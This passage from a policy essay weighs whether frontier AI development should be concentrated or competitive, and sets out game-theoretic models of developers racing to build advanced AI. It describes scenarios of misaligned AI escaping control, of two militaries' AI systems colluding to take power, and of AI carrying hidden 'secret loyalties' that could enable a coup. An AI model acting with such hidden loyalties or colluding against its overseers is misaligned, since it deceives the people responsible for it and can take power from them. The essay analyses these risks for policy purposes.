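- **Equal access:** a developer would have to serve similar customers on similar terms, including those that compete with its own products.
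- **Quality standards:** governments would set minimum standards for safety, reliability and privacy, with audits and possibly licences that they could revoke.
- **Safety spending:** developers would have to invest in safety research in proportion to the risk, as banks must hold capital against losses.
- **Price limits:** a regulator would cap prices or profits if a monopolist abused its position.

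Price limits are the hardest to justify now. A regulator would need to know a developer's costs, which change every few months, and a cap set too low would discourage investment or lower quality. Price limits are also justified only if there is a monopoly, and prices of all but the newest models are falling without regulation. Equal access matters once a few developers both sell models and compete with their customers.

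Safety standards are needed however many suppliers there are, because customers may choose a cheap model whose risks fall on other people. But compliance is largely a fixed cost, so strict rules can increase concentration. A rule that costs each developer $1 billion a year adds $1 per customer for a company with a billion customers and $10 for one with 100 million. Lighter requirements for less capable models would reduce that effect.

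### Why three to five rivals differ from a monopoly

Customers can get much of the benefit of competition from a few strong rivals, as long as those rivals don't collude. In the standard model used by *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), an index of market power equals one divided by the number of equal firms. Going from one firm to five lowers the index from 1 to 0.2, while going from ten to twenty-five lowers it only from 0.1 to 0.04. Most of the drop therefore occurs between a single supplier and a handful, although people often call both markets "concentrated".

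A monopoly could help or harm safety. A monopolist can delay a model without losing customers to a competitor, although it may still owe rent on its compute. Vipra and Korinek also warned that monopoly profits could pay for faster development, so the firm might not choose to slow down. If its safety work is poor, customers have no comparable alternative. A flaw in its model could also disrupt hospitals and banks at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) associates this kind of failure with dependence on a few models.

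With three to five strong developers, customers have alternatives and a regulator can compare the companies' safety records. Each developer also knows that a few months' delay could lose it the most profitable part of the market, since leaders charge their highest prices for abilities that nobody else offers yet. Competition can therefore penalize caution even in a market too concentrated for newcomers to enter. Because there are so few frontier developers, a government can also inspect every one or bind them all with a common rule.

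## Arguments that concentration makes AI safer or more dangerous

Some people want a single organisation to control the most advanced AI, rather than a handful of regulated developers. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman argued that oligarchs can't be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer had already rejected such demands in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution produces them.

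In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examine in detail whether to centralise Western AGI development. They define centralising as merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one, which would need heavy US government involvement. They assume that AGI will arrive too soon for any country except the United States and China to build it first. They call the note rough and are not very confident in its conclusions.

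Advocates of a single project often say that rising costs or national security make it inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson disagree, arguing that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. They add that governments can control private developers through defence contracts and partnerships without merging them.

### Racing between American developers

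Developers have a reason to release a model before their rivals do, even if they haven't finished testing it. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the period between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them, often called superintelligence. A developer might want to pause for several months then to check that its systems pursue the goals it intended. If the United States had only one project, no American competitor could overtake it during the pause.

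The safety benefit of concentration is probably smaller than it first appears. Teams within one project may race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also encourage safety, since companies look for flaws in their rivals' models and publish safety research to appear responsible. They may make safer products too, if customers want and can recognise them.

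That last condition is hard to meet. Customers soon notice if an assistant deletes their files, but they can't tell whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. Competition is therefore more likely to make models reliable than to prevent catastrophes. Several rivals would be as safe as one project only if regulators dealt with the catastrophic risks.

### Would one project be faster or slower?

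A single American project would still compete with China. Hadshar and Davidson reason that a country with a large lead feels less pressure to hurry, so faster American progress now could make it easier to pause later. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and centralising brings its AGI forward by four months. If China responds by bringing its own forward by one month, the American lead grows to nine months, but if China gains five months, the lead shrinks to five and both countries have less time to prepare. A larger lead would also reduce the pressure only if American leaders knew roughly how far ahead they were.

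Pooled compute is the main reason to expect a larger lead. Epoch tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI together used about three to four times as much compute for frontier AI as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so merging all five would have matched roughly 9 to 12 months of that growth. That gain could happen only once, and the merged project would have less compute for research if it kept serving the companies' customers.

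Public money could add to the capital available for frontier AI. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers spending on the scale of the Apollo programme, which at its peak took 0.8 per cent of American GDP, equivalent to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of that spending could pay for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, thousands of times as many as GPT-4 used, about two years earlier than otherwise expected. But private spending has grown quickly, and $244 billion is only about a quarter of the $1 trillion that the industry may spend on chips and data centres in 2027.

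Several things could cancel these gains. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to defend a pause, however large the lead.

Some people who fear rapid progress think the best argument for centralising development is that it would slow AI down. They point to fusion research, in which governments spent most of their money on one type of large reactor and progress slowed. Fusion is a weak precedent, though, because it may have been too difficult with the materials then available. A slower project also gains time for safety research only if nobody outside it catches up. Skilled followers are already less than a year behind, so a year of bureaucratic delay could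 erase the project's lead.

### Fewer chances of building a dangerous system

Fewer projects could also mean fewer opportunities for a disastrous mistake. If each of n projects has an independent probability p of building a system that escapes human control, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing an AI system that doesn't work as intended, the chance that at least one does so is 14 per cent with three projects and 23 per cent with five. The argument for fewer projects assumes that one such system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if all the others worked as intended, because attacking is easier than defending.

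The risks are unlikely to be independent, because developers train their models in similar ways. A flaw in those methods might affect all of the models, and an extra project would then add less risk than the formula implies. A merger might also leave the number of attempts unchanged, because the merged project could build as many risky models as the companies it replaced.

Similar training also makes it less likely that one company's AI could protect people from another's. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers a scenario in which the American and Chinese militaries both rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. The two militaries' systems might cooperate to take power from both governments, even if their goals differed.

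On the other hand, under the formula, having many projects is safer if one success can protect everybody. Suppose each project has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 30 per cent with one project and 83 per cent with five. But the successful developer would have to share its method, and the others would have to adopt it before any of them built something dangerous. Companies have commercial reasons to keep valuable methods secret, so sharing would depend on unusual generosity or a legal duty.

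### Protecting models from theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report that found that preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It uses this claim to argue that security should change, but a spy on a lab's staff may not have stolen its models.

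With fewer projects, thieves have fewer targets. If three companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of having a model stolen, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will. A single project with the same defences and attackers would have a 20 per cent chance. It could also draw on the government's best security specialists.

Hadshar and Davidson point out that a national project would show China how much the United States valued AGI, which might provoke earlier and more determined attacks. If the project grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it would also have more employees who could be bribed and more buildings to protect. In the example, merging would make theft more likely overall if these effects raised the project's own risk of theft above 49 per cent.

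The government could instead provide security for several companies or require them to meet a high standard. Hadshar and Davidson think this is feasible but acknowledge they aren't security experts. They expect a single project to give better protection against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have more reason to try.

Security also can't preserve a lead for long if rivals can catch up without stealing anything, as followers already do within months. Theft would therefore matter most just after a breakthrough that others didn't know how to copy, or if a developer had decided not to release a model's dangerous abilities.

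### Power that nobody can check

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a single project is the power it would give to the people in charge. The project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government. A president can supervise one project much more closely than five, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

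One fear is that a small group could use a single centralized AI project to take control of a country. Coups usually need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that did the same work might not refuse, particularly if someone had given them a hidden bias towards the interests of their developers or a few other people (a "secret loyalty"). Outside experts could look for secret loyalties, but a single project would employ most of the people able to find them. Having several competing companies would not remove the danger, because a chief executive could use the race between them as an excuse to skip internal checks.

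*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that either concentration or wide access is automatically safe. It also argues that concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one should explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available remedies fail. Hadshar and Davidson do much of this by describing how the project would weaken the rivals, customers and officials who might otherwise correct it, but they don't estimate how likely a coup would be.

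Careful design could reduce the danger. The project could train models and test their safety, then let many companies adapt and sell them. The law could forbid it from lobbying, buying media companies or keeping its risk assessments secret. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A competing company must sell good products to survive. A monopoly has to share only as long as the government enforces that duty, and this monopoly would have unusual influence over the government.

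### How one company could gain the same power

One company could become equally powerful without a merger. Cotra notes that the leading American companies have stayed within a few months of each other, but expects a gap of the same length to matter far more if AI greatly accelerates AI research. The top score on Epoch's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead equals about 3.5 points. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would equal about 35 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The leader might then have AI that neither governments nor other companies' AI could defend against.

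Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but Cotra thinks it would be difficult to arrange and would leave each company less time for safety work. She is interested in two other rules, both of which would need independent inspectors:

- **Outside access:** companies would have to sell any model that they use internally.
- **Obedience to the law:** companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this.

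The first rule conflicts with some kinds of caution. A developer that used a new model in house for weeks before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would have to sell the model immediately or stop using it, even for defensive work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a weaker version. The leader would sell cheap access to models somewhat behind its best one, and would sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the best model's effective compute. This version would limit the leader's advantage without putting its most dangerous system on the market.

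### A monopoly shared between countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports a monopoly if several democracies control it. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban other frontier training in their territories and pay one or more companies to carry out training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The resulting lead would let the project slow down when the risks were greatest. The note would accept earlier AGI in exchange for that control.

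The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting its basic goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block a release but couldn't approve one without at least five other founders. Each founder would have a switch to shut down the data centres and would hold part of the encrypted weights, to stop the United States from taking over.

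This proposal answers the objection about power better than a purely American project does. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that the first AGI project might develop into a world government, which is another reason to involve several democracies. But the shared project would make decisions more slowly, and more governments would have to keep its secrets. The United States would also have to give up some control while it was ahead. The author thinks other countries could win this concession by offering money, engineers and chip supplies, or by threatening to withhold them.

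### Restricting access and the single point of failure

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) oppose policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as development licences and bans on open-weight models. They call this approach nonproliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons. The approach is appealing because a government can monitor a handful of developers, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread and that falling costs would force the government to monitor ever more people.

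They also think that successfully restricting access would create new dangers. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. And if a society depends on restricted access for its safety, it will be badly prepared when somebody leaks a model or trains an equivalent. They would rather put the effort into resilience, the ability to limit harm wherever it starts, for example by fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

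One advantage of a common model is that its developer can correct a flaw for all its users at once. Having more developers offers less protection than it seems if their models share weaknesses. Having several suppliers helps most when customers can switch quickly and the models differ enough that the same attack doesn't work on all of them.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. This argument is more convincing for copying existing models than for developing frontier ones. Frontier developers need huge numbers of advanced chips, whose production depends on a few suppliers. But anyone can copy an open-weight model, and the best ones have been only months behind closed models in cyber skills.

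The two sides are closer on timing than they sound. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that early testing can give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the US government has done little to improve resilience. A delay of four to seven months has little value unless hospitals use it to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument would be much weaker against a danger that no amount of preparation could contain. They acknowledge that policies they favour, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they consider that danger speculative.

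### Outside scrutiny and a research commons

Restricted access also limits who can look for problems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research needs. Anthropic used the same fact to justify building its own frontier models, while its critics conclude that more people outside the companies should have access.

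In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example of what can happen when a company controls that access. Anthropic adopted a policy that allowed it to secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system, then reversed it after researchers protested. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to the company's belief that it was entitled to adopt it.

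He compares AI with the internet, which grew quickly because Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and others created systems that anyone could build on without permission. He also argues that medicine and aviation became safer because experts could openly challenge mistakes. This second argument more clearly supports giving outsiders access to evidence and accident reports than giving everyone the technology, since air accident investigators need to examine aircraft but don't need everyone to be able to build them.

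Konwinski proposes a research commons, a shared organisation in which scientists from universities and companies could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for its compute, staff and access to the best models. He concedes that its budget would be smaller than those of the largest companies, but hopes that this would push its researchers towards methods that the companies overlook.

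Followers' spending suggests that a more modest commons is affordable, especially if it starts from open-weight models. Researchers using it could study how models deceive their users, or test ways to control models, without a company's approval. They would still need access from the companies that own the newest models to find dangers that exist only in those models. A law could require companies to give that access for safety testing without making them publish the weights, which would partly address the fear that openness helps careless developers and criminals.

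### Who influences the rules

Supporters of concentration rightly point out that inspectors can learn far more about five developers than about fifty. But the inspectors may come to rely on those five for their information. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that concentration gives the largest companies disproportionate influence over the rules that govern them, and cites the making of the EU's AI Act as an example. Smaller companies can also lobby, through trade associations. But when several strong rivals disagree, a regulator can check one company's claims about what is technically possible against another's. If there were only a single national project, the government would be regulating itself.

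Investors and suppliers have claims on a private developer that make it expensive to hold back a model. A government project could free its managers from those claims, but they would then answer to politicians who might have promised voters they would beat China.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress that this is very unclear. They think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. They would change their minds if several companies proved impossible to secure, if regulation couldn't restrain competition between them, or if China lacked the chips to respond to an American merger. A reliable way to limit a single project's power would also count in favour of centralising.

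These are all disputes about facts, but some are much easier to investigate than others. A government can hire teams to attack several companies' defences and see which ones hold. It can also check whether companies follow existing safety rules when a competitor is close behind. Nobody can test in advance how China would react to a national project, or whether the project's leaders would obey limits on their power once they could ignore them.

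Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose centralising would cut the chance that AI takes over from 10 to 8 per cent but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 5 per cent. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose centralising, because the combined risk rises from 12 to 13 per cent, but someone who considers an AI takeover twice as bad should support it, because counting that risk double makes the total fall from 22 to 21. Hadshar and Davidson say their view depends partly on a factual belief, that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent, and partly on how much they value a future that many people help to shape.

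Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may reply that waiting for agreement also risks other people's lives. Better evidence could narrow that dispute, but it can't settle how much proof a government should need before it restricts a technology.

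People also disagree about whether unchecked power is wrong in itself. If a single project cured diseases and shared its wealth fairly, some would call it a success. Others would object that everyone else was at its mercy, even if its leaders behaved well.

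## Mathematical models of racing and the number of competitors

Much of the dispute about concentration depends on whether competing developers take more risks than a single one would. Several economists and philosophers have studied this with models in which each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The models show which assumptions make competition dangerous, but they can't measure the risk from AI itself.

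### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

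A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The equilibrium then follows in three steps:

1. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ.
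2. Its own AI becomes more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins. With n equal teams that happens 1/n of the time, so the team loses ε/n.
3. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

More teams raise the risk through the second step, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

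| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak can compensate by skimping on safety, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind also skimps. Extra teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception: they make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. With μ at 10, the probability of disaster is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, since only weak teams skimp and the best of five is rarely weak.

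The result about knowledge depends on the strong assumption that even the slightest lead guarantees a win. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), luck also affects who wins. The race is then often safer when developers know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because developers that learn they are far apart compete less. Real AI markets are closer to this version, since a developer with a slightly better model doesn't win every customer.

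### What a month of delay must be worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Several identical developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

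Using a powerful model adds risk of catastrophe every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research gradually reduces both risks. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models.

Gan calls the net benefit of a month's delay by every developer the value of a month, V, and measures it as the reduction in the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If that probability is 75 per cent and V is 8.3 per cent, a month's delay reduces H by 0.083, which lowers the probability to about 73 per cent.

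A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

The right-hand side is the hurdle. Its symbols mean:

- **N** is the number of developers.
- **r** is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent.
- **Π** is the prize, the value of commercial leadership, which only one developer wins.
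- **B** is what each developer is worth without the prize, provided there is no catastrophe. Gan assumes that Π is three times B.
- **κ** is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5.

The formula comes from comparing what a developer gains and loses by finishing one month sooner:

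1. It raises the industry's cumulative hazard by only V/N, because its own models account for one Nth of the danger.
2. It gains r because its payoff arrives sooner. Better odds of the prize are worth another κ × (N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB), where the last fraction is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to lose.
3. It stops speeding up when the loss equals the gain. Multiplying both by N gives the hurdle.

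With three developers, Nr is 0.75 per cent. The prize is half of everything at stake, so the second part is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. Adding the two gives a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent a month.

| Developers | Nr | Competition for the prize | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
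| Three | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | n/a | n/a | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each additional developer weakens the incentive to spend compute on safety in two ways. Every developer counts a smaller share of the danger it causes, and it has one more rival to take the prize from. With four developers, each already spends 95 per cent of its compute on research, which is the most it can spend because safety takes the other 5 per cent, so adding a fifth does not make them any faster.

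A rule that limits every developer at once removes both effects. The developers all finish together, so none of them can improve its odds by hurrying, and whoever sets the rule takes all of the danger into account. The only remaining reason to hurry is that a later payoff is worth less than an earlier one.

### Where the 75 per cent comes from

These probabilities describe an assumed scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the three companies, the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the value of κ that gives this result for three developers. The row for three developers is therefore an input, and the other rows show the effect of changing one thing.

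If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the hurdle for three developers drops to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. If the full-speed probability is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because developers would exceed that speed even without a prize to compete for. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. He expects the risk in a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates, but anyone who thinks it is that low can't use his figures.

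The common rule in the table is extreme because it nearly stops capability research for years. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe in the 75 per cent scenario would be 47 per cent.

Policies aimed at only one of the two causes also help. Without competition for the prize, the probability falls from 75 to 12 per cent. If developers still compete but each takes into account all the danger from its own research, as strict liability might make them do, the probability falls to 33 per cent.

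Extra safety spending achieves less while the race continues. If developers each had to spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety, they would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, using all the compute that had served customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, to have little effect on speed.

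A developer without rivals could achieve a similar reduction while giving up less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a single regulated developer that moves compute from customers to safety early in the takeoff. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received in that period, and the probability falls from 75 to 51 per cent. These figures are for one scenario, in which no competitor is ready to take the customers.

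### One developer's restraint and a common rule

Gan fixes one developer's research share and lets its two rivals respond, to test whether a cautious developer's restraint would slow the others.

| Share of compute the restrained developer spends on research | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one developer holds back | Catastrophe if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit that one developer achieves |
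|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of this benefit comes from the one developer's own restraint. Each developer accounts for a third of the danger, so if one almost stops and the others carry on at 50 per cent, Gan's method of adding up hazards gives a probability of about 61 per cent. The rivals' slowdown lowers it only to 57 per cent. If all the developers use similar methods, an extra one may add less danger than Gan's method assumes, and one developer's restraint would then achieve less.

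When one developer slows down, its rivals may even speed up. Gan finds that if one of N developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer is worth without it, and speed up if it is less. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each developer is worth without it, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's assumed prize is exactly at the threshold for three developers, so a small amount of restraint by one has almost no effect on the others.

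In this model, the three developers wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to follow the coordinated pace. At that pace, another month of delay is worth 0.25 per cent, far below the 8.3 per cent each developer requires, so each would gain by breaking its promise.

### What immediate publication would do

The race in Gan's model would also end if every developer published its capabilities findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so speed wouldn't help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so the developer would have to count all the danger its research added. The hurdle would fall to r, the same as under a common rule.

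Gan argues that real releases fall short because they come late, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read them too. The delay alone restores part of the race, since publishing four months after a discovery gives a developer a head start that raises its odds against each rival by about 35 per cent. An open-weight release may also leave out the training method, which is often what a competitor most needs to make further progress.

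Two other assumptions favour publication. The model includes only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so it leaves out attacks by criminals who use published methods or weights. It also assumes that research costs no money, whereas a real developer that gave away every finding might struggle to recover the billions it had spent. That could slow development too, but by driving away investors rather than making developers more careful.

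### Whether a new developer brings new resources

Gan gives each added developer its own compute, so the industry's total grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. With more firms, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

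Suppose three developers have 100 units of compute each. In Gan's model, a fourth arrives with another 100, bringing the industry's total to 400. In the fixed-pool model, the four share the original 300 and have 75 each. A cautious new developer is closer to Gan's model if it attracts new money and chips, and closer to the fixed-pool model if it takes them from its rivals. The fixed-pool model will become more realistic as the leading developers take up more of the world's AI chips.

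Adding competitors raises the total risk in both models, but neither shows that raising more money is always dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, each firm expects to benefit from reaching AGI, and extra resources can fund more safety as well as more speed. Above that number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

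When there are more firms than that number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. According to the same account, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. This can happen in each model, but the effect may be small, judging by Gan's figures.

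Not every model implies that more competitors raise the risk. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), developers choose how few restrictions to put on their AI. Fewer restrictions make a developer more likely to win, but below some unknown level of restriction, the AI destroys everyone. The total risk depends only on the least restricted AI, not on the number of developers.

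In this model, a single developer is safest, two are often the most dangerous, and adding more makes developers less reckless. With N developers, the reward for a little extra power is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. It falls because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. The danger of having exactly two developers is clearest when developers value the prize much less than they fear the catastrophe.

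Gan finds a similar effect when he assumes that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger instead of an equal share of a fixed total. His formula then gives hurdles of about 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. The fourth developer makes the others slightly less hasty, but total risk still rises in his calculations because there is one more source of danger.

In Polborn's model, every developer ends up choosing the same restrictions, and the one that most values winning determines how strict they can be. A developer that is more careful than its rivals lowers its chance of winning and makes no one safer. In Gan's model, by contrast, a developer's restraint at least removes its own share of the danger.

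### When a leader can wait for its rival

The developers in these models choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady pace, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. When the more capable firm's models exceed the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

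Suppose the threshold rises at half of full speed. A firm developing at full speed makes its own profit grow at a rate of 2, and its rival's development at full speed reduces that rate by 1. Compared with keeping pace with the threshold, racing then raises a firm's growth rate by 1 if it races alone, but only by 0.5 if both race. Fudenberg and Koh compare these gains with the effective hazard, a single number for the risk of racing from the threshold onwards:

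- **Below 0.5:** both firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible, because either would gain by breaking it.
- **From 0.5 to 1:** both racing and restraint are possible equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- **Above 1:** restraint is an equilibrium but permanent racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

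Under restraint, a leader can slow down or stop while the follower races to catch up. The follower adds no danger meanwhile, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. Once they are level, both keep pace with the threshold. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for a safer future. But if its models are already far above the threshold, it may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

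In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader starts slightly ahead. If its rival will show restraint after catching up, slowing down leads to lasting safety. Against a rival that will race whatever happens, the leader's total payoff is 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down reduces the payoff by only 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to make a profit-seeking leader race.

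Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their progress. If the threshold rose at half of full speed, a firm that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators follow companies' internal research. Knowledge of rivals was dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it makes the race safer here because firms can use it to detect a broken promise and respond.

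Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the idea that greater danger encourages restraint. In his model, a rival is already racing towards a winner-takes-all prize, and a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally. Waiting gives no protection, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, slowing down can reduce the shared risk, because a leader that pauses holds back the frontier until its rival reaches it. Tan would change the payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or requiring the winner to share the prize.

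Competition can also make firms too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can each release a model now or test it privately first. If their models are similar, one firm's release shows the other whether its own model is safe, so each may wait for the other to take the risk. As the chance that a model is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. Once the chance is high enough, neither firm releases immediately, whether they compete or coordinate. Similar models also make early release more likely when being first is valuable, because a firm whose own model is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too.

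### Cheap compute for a cautious developer

The model closest to the argument for large capital is Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The formulas are

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B measure how productive the work is, and α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. The exponent θ determines how much harder a more capable model is to make safe, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

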